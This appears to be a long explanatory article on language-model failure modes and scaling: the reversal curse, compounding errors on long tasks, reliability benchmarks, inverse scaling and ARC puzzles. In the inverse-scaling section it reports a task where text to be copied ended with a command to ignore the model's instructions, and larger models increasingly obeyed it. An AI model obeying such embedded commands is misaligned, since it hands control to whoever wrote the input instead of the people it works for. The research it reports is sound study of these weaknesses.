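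This was true at all four model sizes tested, so a 500-fold increase from 350 million parameters made no detectable difference. It also did not help to add a separate set of celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, which might have taught the model that such facts are reversible.

The failure almost disappeared when the fact was in the prompt. Given three worked examples, even the smallest GPT-3 reversed a stated fact at least 96 percent of the time. The model can use attention to find the description in the prompt and copy the name next to it, so it does not need a link between them stored in its parameters.

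Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a parent for 79 percent of them, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent, it named the child only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet, but the researchers know of no human effect as stark as the one in GPT-3.

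### Why the update goes one way

A left-to-right model breaks the probability of a text into factors, each of which depends only on earlier tokens:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

If A is a name and B a description, the text "A is B" trains the model to predict B after A, but not A after B.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) analysed what this does to the parameters of a one-layer transformer. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, give a version with only two tokens, A followed by B. The network keeps a table Y, in which the entry Y[B, A] measures how strongly seeing A supports B as the next token. One step of gradient descent changes the table as follows:

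- Y[B, A] rises by (step size) × (1 − p(B | A)).
- Y[C, A] falls by (step size) × p(C | A), for every other token C.
- Y[A, B] and all other entries for what follows B stay the same.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible tokens and every entry starts at zero. Then p(B | A) and p(A | B) are both 0.001. Training on "A B" brings p(B | A) close to 1 but leaves p(A | B) at exactly 0.001, however long training continues. This matches Berglund's finding that the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

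The proof treats every entry of the table as a separate parameter. In a real network, many entries depend on the same parameters, so an update to one can affect others. Changing the data, the objective or the type of model might therefore make the link spread in both directions.

### Changing the data

The most direct remedy is to train models on text in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" would become something like "mother's Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". These models were far better at reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same total computation.

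A standard transformer can store a fact in both directions if training shows it both. Ordinary scaling would achieve this only where the added text states the fact in the missing order. Golovneva and colleagues note that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because most names and facts are rare. Berglund's tests with 30 paraphrases per fact showed that paraphrases don't help unless they change the order.

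Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, improved a model's answers to reversed questions without training it on reversed facts. Along with facts such as that Alice's husband is Bob, they trained the 1-billion-parameter model on statements that seem to add no information, such as that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice and that the name of Bob is Bob. Accuracy on questions like "The wife of Bob is?" rose from about zero to about 50 percent.

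These statements work by making the network reuse what it has stored. It learns to associate "Alice's husband" with both the name "Bob" and the wife "Alice". Since it also associates "Bob" with the name "Bob", the simplest set of parameters that fits these associations tends to link "Bob" with the wife "Alice" too. Ma and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can learn reversal this way, under simplifying assumptions about how it represents the relations.

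The method is sensitive to the details of training. Adding only "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, and the model sometimes learned to repeat the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife was Bob. Lowering weight decay, the setting that keeps parameters small, from 0.30 to 0.15 cut accuracy from 55 to 12 percent. Still, the experiment contradicts the view that left-to-right transformers can answer a reversed question only if training includes the reversed fact.

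### Changing what the model predicts

Another approach is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the network to restore them from the words on both sides. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse (2023)* reports that GLM, a model whose training objective differs from Llama's, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. A new training method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

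Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two such methods. One used BERT, a 340-million-parameter model in which every position can attend to the text on both sides of it. The other used Gemma 3, an ordinary left-to-right model with 4 billion parameters. Gemma received each sentence twice, first with some words hidden and then in full, and learned to predict the full copy. So when it had to produce "Daphne Barrington", it had already read the title of her film.

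On questions about fictional celebrities, BERT reached 86.4 percent and Gemma 45.0 percent, while ordinary next-token training left Gemma near zero. BERT, the smaller model, did better, so size was not the deciding factor, although the two also differ in architecture and earlier training. Gemma's improvement required only a different arrangement of the text, with no change to its architecture or the formula for the loss.

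When the researchers stopped hiding the entity that answers the reversed question, accuracy fell to zero for both methods, even though the models were still trained to restore other words. The improvement evidently depended on training the models to predict that entity, as it did with reversed text.

Inside the networks, a fact and its reverse also looked no more closely related than some pairs of separate facts, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell the two kinds of pair apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two separate entries, one for each direction, but they can't rule out a more complicated link that their classifier would miss.

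### Text diffusion models

A text diffusion model does not write from left to right. It starts with a row of hidden tokens and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. LLaDA, a model of this kind from 2025, has 8 billion parameters. Jeon and colleagues trained LLaDA, another diffusion model called Dream and three left-to-right models on facts in one order, then asked about the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the reversed questions:

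| Model | Type | Trained from parent to child | Trained from child to parent | General facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, 8 billion | diffusion | 48.3 | 43.7 | 81.5 |
| Dream, 7 billion | diffusion | 50.0 | 54.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | left to right | 15.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | left to right | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | left to right | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

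Jeon and colleagues take Qwen 3.5's scores as a sign that reasoning models are still subject to the reversal curse. But they limited answers to 32 tokens, which leaves hardly any room to reason. With more tokens, a model could list likely people and recall each one's mother in the direction it had learned.

Hiding words during training only partly explains why diffusion models do better on reversed questions. It trains a model to complete "___ is B" with A, but the reversed question, "B is ___", has the gap on the other side. Jeon and colleagues argue that the link from B to A carries over because modern transformers use word positions to decide where attention goes, but leave them out of the information that attention collects. The stored link is then the same whether B comes before or after the gap.

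They tested this on one-layer diffusion models by changing only how the network encodes position. On sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5 percent when the network added position to each token's embedding, 43.1 percent with LLaDA's method, and 99.8 percent with a method that only adjusts attention scores according to distance. A one-layer left-to-right model scored zero. Architecture therefore matters here in combination with the training objective.

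LLaDA's remaining errors come partly from tying a fact to one wording, not only from direction. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained it on statements of the form "A's parent is B". It then answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92 percent of the time and "Who is B's child?" 47 percent of the time. It scored only 24 percent on "Whose child is A?", even though that question asks for the parent in the order it had learned. The paper's remedy, which hides whole names at once and adds some reversed facts, raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" only from 47 to 50 percent.

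### Names and the people behind them

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, asked whether the standard transformer can learn reversal at all. They gave every person and relation its own single token, so the network never had to process names. The training data stated each fact in both directions for some people and in only one direction for the rest. They then tested the network on the missing direction.

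Ordinary left-to-right transformers learned to do this. Wang and Sun scored each answer as one divided by the rank of the correct person in the model's predictions, so a perfect model would score 1. Networks with 1 to 18 layers averaged between 0.81 and 0.98. Training on more facts generally raised scores, but adding layers made little consistent difference.

In real text, the network has to build its representation of a person from the tokens of a name. Wang and Sun suggest that it forms one representation when it reads the name and a different one when it predicts the name, so it doesn't connect the two directions of a fact. When names are similar, an update about one person also changes the representation of another. They compare this to the binding problem, which also arises in pictures with several coloured shapes. Their redesigned network predicts a representation of the next person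 instead of the name. It can learn reversal, but it does worse when more people share parts of their names.

Wang and Sun infer that current transformers lack a built-in tendency to connect the two representations, since the internet already contains more than enough examples of reversible facts. That may be right, but their first experiment also shows that a small change is enough to make reversal work. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that reversing their added statements worked nearly 100 percent of the time when each name was a single token, and about 10 percent of the time when it had three. The way names are split into tokens thus seems to contribute to the reversal curse, as tokenization does to miscounted letters, and developers can change how text is split without giving up the transformer.

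## Small error rates in long tasks and repeated runs

Many obvious failures happen only some of the time. A model that gets a simple step right 99 times out of 100 seems close to perfect, but in a task with a thousand such steps it will make ten mistakes on average.

### How errors compound

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a model that writes one token after another will go astray if the output is long enough. If each step fails with probability e, a run of n steps succeeds with probability

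(1 − e)^n

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a convenient example of a long task. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

| Accuracy per move | Chance of 1,023 correct moves | Moves with an even chance of no error |
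|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.003% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 36% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, who turned the formula around. The number of steps H that a model can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent would barely change its score on a test of single questions, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Sinha and colleagues conclude that such tests can make progress appear to slow while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing exponentially.

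In LeCun's formula, the chance of completing a task of any given length approaches 100 percent as the error rate e approaches zero. If scale keeps reducing e, long tasks fail because of a lack of scale. The architecture would be the cause only if it kept e above some floor, and the formula doesn't show that it does.

The formula also doesn't specify what counts as a step. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write a move, so 99.9 percent accuracy per move corresponds to 99.99 percent per token. In ordinary prose, many tokens have acceptable alternatives, and a single unusual word rarely ruins the text.

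### Catching mistakes and outvoting them

Sinha and colleagues spell out the argument's two assumptions: the probability of an error is the same at every step and independent of earlier steps, and the model never corrects itself.

If a model corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its error rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 percent per move, and its chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle rises from 36 to 90 percent.

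Voting can do even more. Suppose a model attempts every move three times and a program picks the majority answer. The vote can go wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong, which has the probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³

For e = 0.001, the error rate per move falls to about three in a million, and the chance of getting all 1,023 moves right rises to 99.7 percent. The network stays the same but does three times as much computation while answering.

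The calculation works only if the three attempts fail independently. If the model misjudges a position the same way every time, all three votes will go to the same wrong move.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple made the Tower of Hanoi a well-known test of language models with their paper *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave models this and three other puzzles, all of which they could lengthen step by step, and used a program to check every move. Most of the models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a long chain of thought before answering.

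Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves), and with more disks their accuracy fell to zero. Close to that point they also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

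Lawsen, who says Claude Opus did most of the writing of his reply, pointed out a clear mistake in another puzzle, River Crossing. Actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, but models had been given a zero for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from a revised version and noted that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

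Lawsen also objected that a model may stop because the answer is too long. Some models had cut their list of moves short and written that the pattern continues. At ten tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not for 13, and the revised version omits puzzles with more than 12. But length can't explain most of the failures. A ten-disk solution takes only about 10,000 tokens, and the models typically made their first error within the first 100 or so of its 1,023 moves. Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapses well before the token limit and suggests that models choose to stop early, but that doesn't explain why they make wrong moves before stopping.

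Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to know whether a model can carry out the steps itself. The two results are compatible. If a model can write the program but fails even when the algorithm is in its prompt, it has trouble executing the method rather than finding it.

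Two results in the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* fit LeCun's formula badly. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 percent of eight-disk puzzles when the software picked tokens by a random draw, and none when it always took the most probable token. So the errors don't come mainly from unlucky draws, because the model must have given a wrong token the highest probability at some positions.

In addition, Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first error with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve. If every move carried the same risk of error, adding disks would make a flawless solution less likely but wouldn't make the first error come earlier. The result suggests that the risk isn't constant, but 25 attempts per puzzle size are too few to be conclusive.

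### Errors that build up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a mechanism that would make accuracy collapse without any failure of reasoning. Each step of a repetitive task depends on only a few tokens, but attention also gives the irrelevant ones a little weight, and these small errors add up as the text grows. Because the network picks whichever token is closest, it writes the right one until the total error passes a threshold, and then it writes a wrong one.

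Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise per token, and the other measures in how many directions the answer can plausibly go wrong. If there are two such directions, the accuracy on a task of length c is

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

The table compares this curve, with r set to 0.00002 for illustration, to a constant error rate per step that gives the same accuracy at length 200:

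| Length of task | Accumulating noise | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 92% |
| 100 | 99% | 84% |
| 200 | 71% | 71% |
| 400 | 27% | 51% |

As noise accumulates, accuracy stays nearly perfect for a while and then falls steeply. The same process is at work throughout, even though the drop looks like a sudden loss of ability.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including multiplication and reversing a list, with three models from 2025 and about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the model a rule for choosing which disk to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counting from the right. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the third disk moves. They also labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised list of moves wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed on long runs, close to the predicted curve.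 The formula for independent errors generally fitted their data poorly.

The one complete exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Its errors did not follow such a curve until the prompt specified a method, perhaps because the model otherwise uses different methods for numbers of different lengths.

A good fit with two adjustable numbers is only modest evidence for the mechanism, because Raju and Netrapalli examined the models' answers and not their attention, and a version in which the noise builds up more slowly fitted about as well. They found some further support by changing the prompt, having the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying so that a power of x marked each digit's place. This makes it easier for attention to find the right digit, and Flash then multiplied more accurately than Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

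### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without a chain of thought.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best one, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 percent per turn to produce this result, far higher than the model's error rate at the start.

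To find out why accuracy declined, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, or with a mixture that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the text causes part of the decline. It fell further as the share of errors increased.

A network is more likely to make a mistake when its earlier mistakes are still in its context. Researchers call this self-conditioning and attribute it to the training objective, because a network trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent, so it underestimates how often long tasks fail.

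Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, although the task required no additional knowledge and even mid-sized models could do a single step. But self-conditioning didn't weaken in larger models, and if anything it grew stronger. Models trained to reason before answering did not show it.

Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not do four additions at once, while DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture and number of parameters, did over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5, the best model of 2025 in this test, reached more than 2,100. The difference between V3 and R1 must come from post-training and from computation while answering.

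Sinha and colleagues combined several parallel answers from a model by voting, but this did not reproduce the gains from a larger model. One would expect this result if the attempts tend to share the same mistakes.

### A million moves without an error

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system around a language model, and the system made every move correctly. Relatively small models without a long chain of thought were good enough.

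The system asks for one move at a time, each in a fresh request that contains only the information needed for that move. The model never sees a long text or its own earlier mistakes, which removes both of the problems that Sinha's group found. For every move, the software collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the right answer wins is

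p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For a model that gets 99 percent of single moves right, this gives:

| Required lead | Wrong decisions | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four votes takes only about four answers per move on average, because the model's answers rarely differ. Each vote added to the required lead makes wrong decisions about a hundred times rarer, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

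Voting amplifies the model's most likely answer, even when it is wrong. If the right move has a probability of only 40 percent at some position, requiring a lead of four votes lowers its chance of winning to 16 percent. Meyerson and colleagues state that their method requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one at any step. To reduce shared errors, their system also discards answers whose form looks suspicious and asks the model again. They consider bad formatting a sign that the reasoning may be wrong too.

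The run shows that a small error rate doesn't rule out very long tasks, but not that a model could organise one, since people divided the work into steps beforehand. Many tasks have no obvious division into steps, and in many it is hard to tell whether two differently worded answers agree. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program also solves the puzzle without errors.

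### Sixteen correct answers in a row

Errors also accumulate when people ask a model many short questions. Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each with an original task and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but not the underlying logic. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the prompts include a picture and 228 are text only.

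Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96 and 98 percent of prompts correctly in a single attempt. On the family score, which requires every answer in a family to be correct, those five averaged 85.8 percent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. The weakest model scored 18.6 percent.

The family score covers 16 answers, four attempts at each of four prompts (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models answered without web search or code, so they couldn't write a program to do the counting.

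A more lenient score gives credit for success in at least one of the repeated attempts. The top five models all reached 100 percent, so each could solve every kind of task in the exam at least some of the time. Across 12 representative models, the lenient score was at least 98.5 percent, while the strict score ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent. Models evidently differ much more in how consistently they solve easy tasks than in whether they can solve them.

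### Failures cluster on certain tasks

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the exam, answered 97.8 percent of prompts correctly in a single attempt. If its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right with a probability of

0.978^16 = 0.70

It actually managed this for 92.4 percent of families. The same holds for the top five as a group. Their single-attempt scores of 96 to 98 percent would give family scores of 52 to 72 percent, well below the actual average of 85.8 percent.

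The errors must therefore cluster in a few families. Four attempts at each of 544 prompts give 2,176 answers, of which about 48 are wrong at an error rate of 2.2 percent. If those errors were spread at random, about 41 of the 136 families would contain at least one, and most of those would contain only one. Astra failed only about 10 families, so it must have given nearly five wrong answers in each on average.

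On most easy tasks, the model is more reliable than its average suggests, but on a few it fails repeatedly, and asking again helps less with those. A majority vote over repeated answers would still correct a prompt that the model gets right two times out of three, but not one that it usually gets wrong. We can't tell from the overall scores how many prompts there are of each kind.

Across all the models, 73 percent of wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23 percent. Only 58 percent of the prompts include a picture, so the error rate on those was at least about twice the rate on text-only prompts.

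The models improved far more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones when they were given more computation to reason before answering. A model can use a longer chain of thought to recheck a sum, but it may not recover a detail that it failed to take from the picture. This gap also limits what the long-task results can show about vision, since the running totals and disk moves are all in text.

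### How hard the exam is for people

Kelly and colleagues chose only tasks that some model had failed, which inflates the error rates and may also affect the ranking. They selected the tasks in May and June 2026 using two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A company's newer models may share weaknesses with its older ones. If so, the selection would have favoured OpenAI, whose models took the first two places. The published results don't show whether this happened.

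People also make mistakes on these tasks. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original task correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8 percent in a single attempt. The best five models scored higher. A family score for people would be a fairer comparison, but nobody seems to have published one. If people's errors were independent, they would get all 16 answers right for only about 21 percent of families, but their errors probably cluster too. A person who miscounts the mugs will usually see the mistake when somebody points it out.

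## What happened to known failures as models grew

A single round of tests, such as Humanity's First Exam, shows which failures exist but not whether they are disappearing, so researchers measure the same error in models of increasing size.

### What the shape of the curve permits one to infer

If an error's rate falls steadily towards zero as models grow, that suggests the error comes from a lack of scale. The rate may still fall too slowly for scaling to be a practical fix, as with errors on images altered to fool a classifier.

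A flat curve is the hardest to interpret. The architecture may be the limit, but the networks may also all still be too small, as Cosma's smallest was for the letter tasks, or the training data may have a gap, as with the reversal curse.

An error rate that rises with network size is more informative. A larger network can generally compute anything that a smaller one of the same design can, since its extra parts can contribute nothing. So if the small network can do the task, the larger one's failure can't be an architectural limit, and something in the training must favour the wrong answer. This inference doesn't hold if the small network scored well by luck.

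The error can also rise and then fall as models grow. Researchers call this U-shaped scaling because they usually plot accuracy, which falls and then rises. Someone who measured only the small and medium-sized models would wrongly predict that accuracy keeps falling in the largest ones.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that 11 of the 99 submissions won a prize. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98 percent of the time, so the models' mistakes on these tasks are mostly obvious to people. No submission won a higher prize, partly because none showed serious consequences outside the test.

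Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then gave all 11 tasks to Google's PaLM. Its largest version has 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. The table shows five of the tasks, with GPT-4's results where McKenzie's group had them:

| Task | Right answer | Contest models, as size grew | PaLM | GPT-4 |
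|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a quote that ends in "heavy": "Absence makes the heart grow…" | heavy | got worse | slight recovery at the largest size | below chance |
| Redefine π as 462 and give its first digit | 4 | got worse | got worse | no result |
| Round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits: 94000 or 93786.33? | 94000 | mostly fell well below chance | strong recovery | no result |
| Was a bet with a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of winning $5 a good decision, given that it won? | no | mostly fell below chance | strong recovery | did well |
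| If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | yes | fell from nearly 100 percent to nearly 0 | partial recovery | nearly perfect |

As PaLM grew, its accuracy fell and then recovered on six of the 11 tasks, rose throughout on one and kept falling on four. Wei and colleagues warn that a recovery doesn't mean a model has solved the task. On several of the six, the largest PaLM was still no more accurate than the smallest.

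They suggest that these tasks contain an easier task that competes with the real one. In the rounding question, the easier task is rounding to two decimal places. Suppose a model does the real task on a share t of the questions, does the easier one on a share d, and guesses between two options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = t + (1 − t − d) / 2

A small model that can do neither task guesses and scores 50 percent. A middle-sized one that does the easier task instead of the real one on 80 percent of the questions, and guesses on the rest, scores 10 percent. A large one that does the real task on 90 percent and the easier one on the rest scores 90 percent. The middle-sized model does worse than chance because it has learned the wrong kind of rounding. Wei and colleagues call the idea speculative and did not test it, but it accounts for both the fall and the later rise in accuracy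 without any change in the architecture.

The questions about "heavy" and π probably have a different cause. Larger models know familiar phrases and meanings better, and they seem to rely less on a prompt that contradicts them. The same tendency toward probable text made GPT-4 write "changed" instead of "chanted". McKenzie and colleagues found it hard to predict whether scale would reverse this effect, and GPT-4 did worse on the quotes than every GPT-3 model. On a related task, copying a sentence that contains a typo, instruction training made performance decline more steeply with model size in some families.

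A falling score can be poor evidence that larger models lost an ability, as it is for the question set that includes the one about John. The right answer to every question in that set was "yes", so a small model that habitually answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent without using any logic.

On another task, the error fell and then rose with scale. The model had to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any commands in them, and the last sentence told it to ignore its instructions. Models learned to copy at around 10²¹ operations of training computation, but beyond that they increasingly obeyed the command. McKenzie and colleagues expect this problem to persist with scale because ordinary training does not distinguish instructions from other text. They propose marking the parts of the input with special tokens or embeddings. This would change how the network encodes its input,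 which counts as a change of architecture under the definition used here.

Putting one solved example in the prompt, a much easier change, also worked. When Wei and colleagues did this, accuracy no longer fell steadily as models grew on any of the four remaining tasks. When they added a chain of thought as well, accuracy rose with size on three of them, although on the redefinition task this was only because the smaller models did worse than before.

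### Inverse scaling in 2026

More recent work still finds questions that larger models answer less accurately than smaller ones. The 2026 paper *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* compares models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. It found inverse scaling on 3.9 to 11.3 percent of the questions, depending on the test. On those questions, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48 to 68 percent, and those with 70 billion or more scored 41 to 54 percent.

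The paper calls the effect very large, but it measured the effect on questions chosen because they show it. In any big collection of questions, larger models will do worse on some by chance. The paper also argues that agreement between the four model families rules out causes specific to one architecture. It does rule out causes tied to small differences in design, but all four families are transformers, so it can't rule out causes that transformers share.

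Whether forecasts improve or worsen as models become more capable can depend on the score, as *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found. More capable models did better on the Brier score, which grades the probability a model gives to a yes-or-no event. The same outputs did worse on CRPS, which grades a forecast of an uncertain number. CRPS in effect adds up the Brier scores for every threshold the number might pass, so it heavily penalizes a confident forecast far from the real value. The paper attributes the worse CRPS results to such overcommitment and reports that it persists in the most capable models tested.

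### No level of difficulty without errors

A model's average error matters less to its users than whether some questions are easy enough to leave to it unchecked. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for such questions in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams, and compared the results with how hard people find each question.

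Larger models, and models with more training to follow instructions, gave more correct answers and did better on questions that people find easier. But even the largest still made mistakes on the easiest questions. These models also declined fewer questions than earlier ones and gave more answers that sounded sensible but were wrong. Reliability, in the sense that a user can predict where a model will fail, had not improved along with accuracy.

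In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the study, Schellaert concludes that developers need to fundamentally change the design of general-purpose AI. But the experiment compared sizes and training methods within families of transformers, so it can't show that a different design would have an error-free zone.

Zhou's group later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but described them as anecdotal and gave no error rates. Humanity's First Exam gives a better idea of the situation in late 2026, when the best models still failed on easy questions, though rarely.

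### Models of one family fail alike

If scale removed failures one kind at a time, large models should make different kinds of errors from small ones. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) compared the wrong answers that models of different sizes gave to the same 15,000 school and competition mathematics problems. They used another language model to sort the errors into categories, then ranked the categories by frequency.

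Researchers ranked categories by the combined errors of three Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared the ranking with that of the 72-billion-parameter version. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.88 for Llama and below 0.5 between the two families. With 20 categories, a correlation of 0.91 means that a category typically moves by two or three places, while 0.46 means about six.

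Larger models made fewer errors. Qwen's accuracy on the harder of the two problem sets rose from 42 percent at 32 billion parameters to 63 percent at 72 billion. The mix of the remaining errors hardly changed. The ranking covers only kinds of error, so a small and a large model with the same mix may fail on different problems.

Wu and colleagues suggest that models of one family share weaknesses because they share parts of their architecture, tokeniser, training text and post-training. They stress that this explanation is plausible but not established. Rankings correlate only weakly between families, even though Qwen and Llama are both transformers of very similar design. If attention itself determined the mix of errors, their rankings should agree much better. The tokeniser, data and post-training are therefore likelier sources of the weaknesses peculiar to one family.

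### Puzzles built to be easy for people

The longest record of tests on a deliberately chosen weakness comes from the ARC puzzles. In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. His puzzles therefore require little beyond ideas children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and every puzzle has its own rule.

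Each puzzle in the original ARC-AGI benchmark shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling every closed outline with red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines rules in more complicated ways. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the controls and the goal.

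The main jumps in scores had quite different causes:

| Comparison | Version | Score, in percent | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4o | 1 | 0 to 5 | mostly scale |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 1 | 5 to 75.7 | reinforcement learning, practice on ARC puzzles, computation while answering |
| o3 with 172 times the computation | 1 | 75.7 to 87.5 | computation while answering |
| Competition winner, 2025 to 2026 | 2 | 24 to 91 | model, training and software together |
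| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 7.8 to 62.7 | not disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning preserved | 3 | 62.7 to 99.9 | the software around the model |

### From GPT-3 to o3

Only the first and smallest of these jumps seems to come mainly from scale. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), points out that going from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o took four years.

OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7 percent in December 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length, and also trained it on the public practice puzzles. The version OpenAI released four months later was different. Reinforcement learning uses training computation, so part of this jump counts as scale on the definition used here. But it also changes what the training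 rewards, and no published comparison separates the two effects.

Other results suggest that the amount of training was not decisive. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that o1, an earlier reasoning model, scored at most 32 percent on ARC-AGI. But the researcher Jeremy Berman got 53 percent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, by using software that repeatedly varied and tested the programs the model wrote.

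The second o3 score doesn't count as a gain from scale, because the same network produced it by using about 172 times as much computation while answering. The extra computation cut the share of unsolved puzzles by roughly half, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent.

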